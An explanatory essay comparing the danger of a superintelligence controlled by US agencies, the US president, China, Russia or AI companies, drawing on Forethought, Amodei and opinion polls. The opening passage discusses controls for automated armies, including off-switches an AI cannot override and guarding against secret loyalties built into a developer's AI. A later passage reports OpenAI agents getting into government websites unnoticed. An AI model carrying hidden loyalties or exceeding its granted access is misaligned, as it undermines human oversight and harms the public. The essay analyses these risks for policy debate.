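Forethought suggests ways to build checks into an automated army. Each officer could be limited to commanding a small group of machines, or large operations could require several people's approval, with a court able to veto illegal orders. The army could buy from companies that used different AI developers, so that a secret loyalty built into one developer's AI would not affect every weapon. Each machine could have a remote off-switch that its AI could not override. More speculatively, a rule could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

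Nobody should have the final say over all these checks, either. Forethought considers having AI systems defer to a committee when the law is unclear, but points out that the committee could then stage a coup. If a supreme court declared itself the government today, soldiers would probably ignore it, and an automated army would need some equivalent safeguard.

Even ambitious leaders have a reason to agree to such rules now, because none of them can be sure who will end up with the strongest AI. Once a leader expects to have it, they will have much less reason to agree.

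## Comparing the fears: US agencies, foreign states and companies

The argument against unchecked power applies to anyone who might control a superintelligence, but some are closer than others to having such power. The table compares five possible controllers as of December 2026. The US president has a separate row because he can give orders to the NSA, the Pentagon and many other agencies at once.

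| Controller | Access to frontier models | Coercive power today | Record of abuse | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and Pentagon | Early, but companies supply the models | Enormous abroad, with legal limits at home | Watch lists of protesters, bulk collection of phone records | The president, Congress, courts, suppliers |
| US president | Can put pressure on every leading company | More than any other American, if subordinates obey | Political spying under both parties; retaliation against Anthropic, by one court's finding | Congress, courts, voters, officials who refuse |
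| China's leaders | Months behind, with far fewer chips | Army, police and courts that answer to the Party | Mass detention in Xinjiang, censorship | Rivals inside the Party; foreign powers, but only abroad |
| Russia's leaders | Mostly models based on foreign ones | Nuclear weapons, army, police | Arrests of protesters, invasion of Ukraine | Rivals in the elite; foreign powers, but only abroad |
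| A leading AI company | The best, including unreleased models | Almost none | One company's slanted chatbot | Its government, competitors, staff |

### Where people would dispute the table

The NSA's record looks long partly because senators, judges and reporters have been investigating it for fifty years. Outsiders know how police in Xinjiang chose people for detention mainly because somebody leaked the documents, so the Chinese government has probably done more that nobody abroad has heard about. AI companies have the shortest record, but most of them are young and none has commanded police or soldiers, so they have had no chance to show how they would use that kind of power.

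People also disagree about whether access to AI matters more than the power its controller already has. Those who fear companies most think a superintelligence could supply whatever its owner lacked, for instance by designing weapons. But states start far ahead in other kinds of power. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, while no company earns as much as 1%. A company would also have to make up for having no army, courts or power to tax before its government noticed, whereas a president needs only the AI and can buy it.

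The two American government rows list the most checks in the last column. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that these will be enough, because they evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A court might take six months to rule on an order that an AI workforce had carried out in an afternoon. The president is also one of the main checks on the agencies. Almost everyone in Washington would oppose the NSA if it defied the White House, but if it helped a president spy on opponents, the president would no longer be a check on it. People who say they fear the NSA may therefore really fear what a president could do with it.

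China's leaders face few legal limits, but their own system makes them less effective. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains that a general good enough to win wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal people over capable ones, and govern worse as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help dictators avoid this problem by watching officials more closely or replacing them, though the title suggests they doubt it will be easy. If it worked, the Chinese government would become more competent and its leaders would have less to fear from rivals in the Party.

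Few people expect Russia to build a superintelligence first, but it still belongs in the comparison if a stolen or copied model would be enough to do serious harm. Russia's leaders have also been more willing than China's to invade their neighbors in recent decades.

A company's government could stop it, but only if officials knew what the company was doing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the White House accord of September 2026 names no public authority to receive the companies' reports or punish the companies. That same week, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator, and that it had not noticed at first. Officials who rely on a company's own reports will not learn about incidents the company has failed to notice.

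### One attempt to estimate the risks

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published through Forethought's newsletter on November 26, 2026, a writer using the name nonplus gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would put the risk from such cases at about 11.5%. The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government was much lower, at 5%, but he did not assume superintelligence. A small group in control would also not necessarily be totalitarian.

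These numbers are largely guesses, since nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and the order of the dangers is probably more useful than the percentages.

Most of the risk comes from presidents and other national leaders. According to nonplus, the two most likely routes are a dictatorship pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because their own government would probably notice their growing power and could stop them.

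Even so, 8% is about a third of the total. Companies also take part in one of the two largest routes, in which a president and a company each supply what the other lacks.

The 8% estimate depends heavily on the government noticing in time and wanting to act. Someone who expects AI progress to become extremely fast, as in Cotra's account of how a company could overpower a country, should probably choose a higher number.

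### Amodei's ranking, and his interest in it

Anthropic's chief executive has published a ranking of his own. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), considers who has the most access to AI, who already has the most political power, and who has a history of repression. He lists four groups "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
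2. Democracies with strong AI industries, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centers, because their governments could seize the data centers and run AI there, though they could not develop better models.
4. AI companies, because they have the models and millions of users but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

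Russia is not on the list by name. It presumably belongs in the third group, but it has few of the chips that make that group dangerous.

Amodei says that, as the head of an AI company, he finds it "somewhat awkward" to discuss the last group. He ranks a foreign competitor's government first and his own industry last. He also wants to stop sales of chips and chip-making tools to China, which would hold back the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir.

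These interests are a reason to check his argument, but they don't show that it is wrong. He gave second place to the category that includes his largest government customer, and a month later he lost that customer because he refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. nonplus also considers companies acting alone less dangerous than governments, for almost the same reason.

The two differ more over partnerships. Amodei ranks governments and companies separately, though he says the connection between them needs limits. His company was working for the Pentagon when he wrote this, so readers might have wanted to know how dangerous he thought such partnerships could become.

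He also concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. A government can be terrible for its own citizens without being the greatest threat to everyone else, and people in other countries may rank the dangers differently.

### Whom people trust in other countries

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the sample outside the United States as 28,333 adults. In the median country, 53% had "some" or "a lot of" trust in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China, according to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* puts median trust in people's own governments at 55%, with a range from 22%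 in Greece to 89% in India.

The answers partly reflect people's general opinion of a country. In Turkey, for example, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. The answers also vary by age. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or older.

China's reputation has since improved. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, reports that most of the countries Pew surveyed now see China more favorably than the United States. Pew also asked about AI again, surveying more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, as Lippert (2026) describes in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) names Bangladesh,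 Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trusted China most. The headline of *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, sounds like a worldwide result, but the result it describes covers only 12 countries and regions.

Pew asked about regulating AI, and someone might trust a government to do that without wanting it to own a superintelligence. The answers still help to explain why people outside the US may not share American fears. Somebody in Malaysia can't help vote out a US president or sue the NSA, as an American can, and has no vote in China either, so American elections and courts make less difference to which country seems safer.

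### Government or companies

Americans worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on September 30, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first answer covers terrorists as well as presidents and chief executives, so it is only a rough measure of fear about who would control AI. But 74% also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

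Polls that compare companies with the government seem to contradict each other. The main ones are Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, an earlier Fox News poll, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The table shows shortened versions of their questions.

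| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Voters | Who should oversee AI? | The industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Adults | How confident are you that the government will regulate AI effectively, and that companies will develop and use it responsibly? | "Not too much" or none: government 67%, companies 59% |
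| Fox News, June 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Which is the greater threat to the country's future? | Big Tech 52%, big government 47% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety? | The US government 49%, AI companies 15% |

The most common answers to the last three questions are compatible. A voter might see Big Tech as the greater threat and expect the government to regulate it badly, but still want officials to make the final decisions because nobody else can overrule a company.

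Answers seem to depend heavily on whether a question mentions "the government" or the president. Nearly half of Verasight's sample wanted the government to settle disputes, but only about one voter in nine wanted the president to oversee AI. Many people also apparently judge the government's ability to handle AI by who is running it. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 74% in 2026, under Donald Trump. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%.

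Fear of companies has grown. In 2019, 58% of voters told Fox News that big government was the greater threat, while 35% chose Big Tech. Anthropic's own survey later found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI. The polling firm YouGov conducted the survey online with 51,993 people in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

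One survey came closer to asking who should control superintelligence. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose somebody picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business.

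Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligence. These voters don't necessarily want the government to build it instead.

### Why people who agree on the danger want opposite policies

Two people can be equally afraid that someone will use AI to seize permanent power and still disagree about what to do, because a policy that restrains one possible controller often helps another. Suppose both put the total risk at 25%, but one attributes most of it to China and the other to the US president. A national superintelligence project might halve the risk from China by keeping the United States ahead, but double the risk from the president by giving him a more powerful tool. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two outcomes cannot both happen.

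| | Person who mostly fears China | Person who mostly fears the president |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from China | 20%, falling to 10% | 5%, falling to 2.5% |
| Risk from the president | 5%, rising to 10% | 20%, rising to 40% |
| Total risk | 25%, falling to 20% | 25%, rising to 42.5% |

The first person should support the project and the second should oppose it, even though they agree on how it would work. Real disputes are harder to settle because people also disagree about how a project would work. Limits on chip sales to China, for example, appeal to someone who fears a Chinese lead, but someone who fears an American monopoly may see a strong Chinese competitor as a useful check.

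Sargent and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed people on how concerned they would be, on a ten-point scale, if China led the world in AI. Each extra point was associated with about 14% higher odds of trusting the US government to run advanced AI, compared with choosing "none of the above", and 11% higher odds of trusting private firms. Concern about China had no clear relationship with support for either kind of partnership. People who thought it more important to monitor AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. These are correlations, so they don't show that fear of China causes people to trust American institutions.

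In a September 2026 poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, while about 80% said the same about keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults and that 39% of them trusted neither party to handle AI well.

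A policy can also lose support because of who proposes it. Verasight asked about a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund. Among Republicans, 59% supported the plan when the question did not mention Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it, and 48% did when it mentioned him.

Outside inspection is easier to agree on because it could reduce both risks in the example. In the same survey, 89% of Americans wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But both questions were about companies, and the public might be more divided about letting outsiders inspect AI systems run by the NSA or the Pentagon.
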